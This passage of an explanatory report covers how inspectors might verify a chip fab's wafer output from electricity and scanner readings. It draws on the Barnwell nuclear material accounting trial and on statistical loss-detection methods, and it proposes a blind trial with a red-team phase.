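A year of low utilisation pushes the estimates the other way. If the hypothetical fab's output fell by a quarter to 450,000 wafers, with 70 percent of its electricity use fixed as before, energy per wafer would rise by 23 percent. The error depends on what the inspectors meter, if they keep using the previous year's factors:

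| Reading | Output inferred when the fab really makes 450,000 |
|---|---|
| Site electricity | 555,000 |
| Electricity of the process tools | 498,000 |
| Scanner passes | 457,000 |

The scanner estimate is too high because the fab still makes 2.5 million passes on test wafers, which are now a larger share of the total. Even with counters on every scanner, an honest fab would appear to have about 7,000 undeclared wafers unless the inspectors updated that share. If they estimated output from site electricity, it would appear to have over 100,000.

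### Trials and methods from nuclear accounting

Nobody appears to have published a trial of metering a fab to verify its output. The closest work aims to save energy. In *Exploit the value of production data to discover opportunities for saving power*, Yu, Kuo and Chung (2016) used data from a real fab to estimate how many kilowatt-hours groups of tools use each time they process a wafer. Their model related this electricity use to 19 factors, including batch size, processing time and uptime, and they found possible savings of about 17 percent. A fab that achieved all those savings could process about 21 percent more wafers with the same tool electricity, so inspectors could not treat the electricity used per wafer as a constant.

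Nuclear engineers have run the kind of trial that fabs lack. In *Can a Safeguards Accountancy System Really Detect an Unauthorized Removal?* (1982), Ehinger and Ellis, engineers at Allied-General Nuclear Services, described the company's trial at its Barnwell reprocessing plant in South Carolina. The plant's conventional accounting would have closed a balance every six months on 7,500 kg of plutonium. An error limit of 0.5 percent on that amount is 38 kg.

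To see whether frequent readings could do better, the company ran part of the plant for seven separate weeks in 1980 and 1981, with natural uranium in place of plutonium. It measured the solution that came out and fed it back in at the start, so the engineers always knew how much uranium was really there. Computers used the plant's ordinary process instruments to calculate the inventory every hour. Teams from the Oak Ridge and Los Alamos national laboratories acted as inspectors.

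The operators made 22 sudden removals, from a few hundred grams to 5 kg, and seven gradual ones of 5 to 10 kg over 12 to 16 hours. They announced all of these, and nearly all showed up in the data. For the last test, the operators could choose how to take at least 8 kg within an 80-hour period. They bled off 9.1 kg through a pipe near the end of the process.

The plant's own monitoring group had to find the loss, and its estimate shows how several imperfect readings narrow down an answer:

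1. The hourly inventories showed 16.4 kg missing over the period.
2. About 2.4 kg of that had gone out in liquid waste, which left 14 kg.
3. The missing amount grew by about 100 grams an hour after allowing for the waste, which implied only about 8 kg over 80 hours.
4. Flow readings pointed to the stretch between the last separation column and the product tank, and a separate balance there gave about 10 kg.

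The group accused the operators of taking 8 to 14 kg from that stretch, and the operators confessed. The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than a real inspection. The group knew that the operators had removed at least 8 kg, and roughly when, so it never had to decide whether anything was missing. The laboratories acting as inspectors mostly accepted the plant's data without verifying them. The removal was also fairly large, about 2 percent of the uranium that passed through in 80 hours. The same share of the hypothetical fab's output would be about 13,000 wafers a year.

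Dayem, Hakkila and colleagues (1982) analysed the runs for Los Alamos in *Materials Loss-Detection Sensitivities Using Process-Grade Measurements at AGNS BNFP*. In one day they had a 50 percent chance of detecting a loss of 4 to 18 kg of uranium, depending on the area of the plant, with a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the errors were normally distributed, a 95 percent chance of detection would have required a loss of about 7 to 33 kg. *Demonstration of near-real-time accounting*, a summary of the same runs, notes that most of the instruments were there to control the process and nobody had optimised them for accounting. A fab's existing sensors would have the same limitation.

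Statisticians have since developed formal ways to combine such readings. They usually start from a residual, which is a measurement minus its predicted value. At a fab, the prediction would be the reading that the declared output implies. Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015), in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, simulated a plant with 13 vessels and followed a daily residual for each one, plus a residual for the balance of the whole plant. For each series they kept a running total, known as Page's cusum:

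*Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k)*

Here *rₜ* is the day's residual and *k* is a small allowance that keeps ordinary noise from accumulating while a steady loss still builds up. They compared two alarm rules. One used the largest of the 14 running totals and was better at finding a loss from a single vessel, while the other used the average and was better at finding a loss spread over all of them. In a fab, the largest total would be better for detecting a doctored counter on one scanner, and the average would be better for detecting extra wafers that pass through every tool.

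No rule is best against every kind of diversion, and using several rules means dividing the permitted false alarms among them. Burr and colleagues kept the total at 5 percent a year. They also point out that frequent readings don't help detect a loss that is the same in every period, because the most sensitive test for it is the sum of all the balances. For a fab, that sum corresponds to the yearly total in the error budget.

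Yılmaz, Hou and Hero (2016), in *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations*, simulated an enrichment plant with two kinds of observation. Their method learns the plant's normal patterns during a training period and raises an alarm when later observations differ enough from them. The training period has to be free of diversion, and inspectors could not assume that at a fab that might have been hiding wafers from the start.

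### A trial that would test the budget

A trial in a fab would be simpler than the one at Barnwell because nobody would have to remove anything. The fab could run its ordinary production, leave some wafers out of its weekly declaration to the inspectors, and sell those wafers as usual. A referee would track the true count using the fab's records and a camera where finished wafers leave.

Three teams would work separately, one with site meters, one with tool-group meters and delivery records, and one with scanner counters. After about three months of calibration against the referee's count, the blind weeks would begin. A random draw would decide how much the fab left out each week, and in about half the weeks it would leave out nothing. Each team would report its estimate and whether it would raise an alarm. Because wafers take months to finish, the teams would estimate the processing done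 each week, and the referee would convert the true count into the same unit.

Counting alarms is a slow way to test the budget. To be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5 percent, a team would need 59 honest weeks in a row without an alarm. Comparing each estimate with the true figure would be faster, because the referee could estimate the size of the random error to within about 13 percent from 30 weekly comparisons.

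The systematic error is harder to measure because each fab would provide only one example of it. Data from five fabs would give its typical size only to within about 35 percent. The five should include one fab ramping up a process and one running well below capacity.

In the last phase, a few of the fab's process engineers would try to hide as much output as possible for three months. They could shorten recipes, remove exposures, cut the resist dispense and label products as test wafers, provided the chips still passed their tests. Unlike the group at Barnwell, the inspectors would not know whether the engineers had hidden anything. The referee would compare the hidden amount with the bound from the inspectors' linear programme. If the engineers hid more than the bound without tampering with a sensor, they must have used a route the inspectors had not listed or run a tool faster than the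 inspectors thought possible. The inspectors could then correct the programme before using it at an uncooperative fab.
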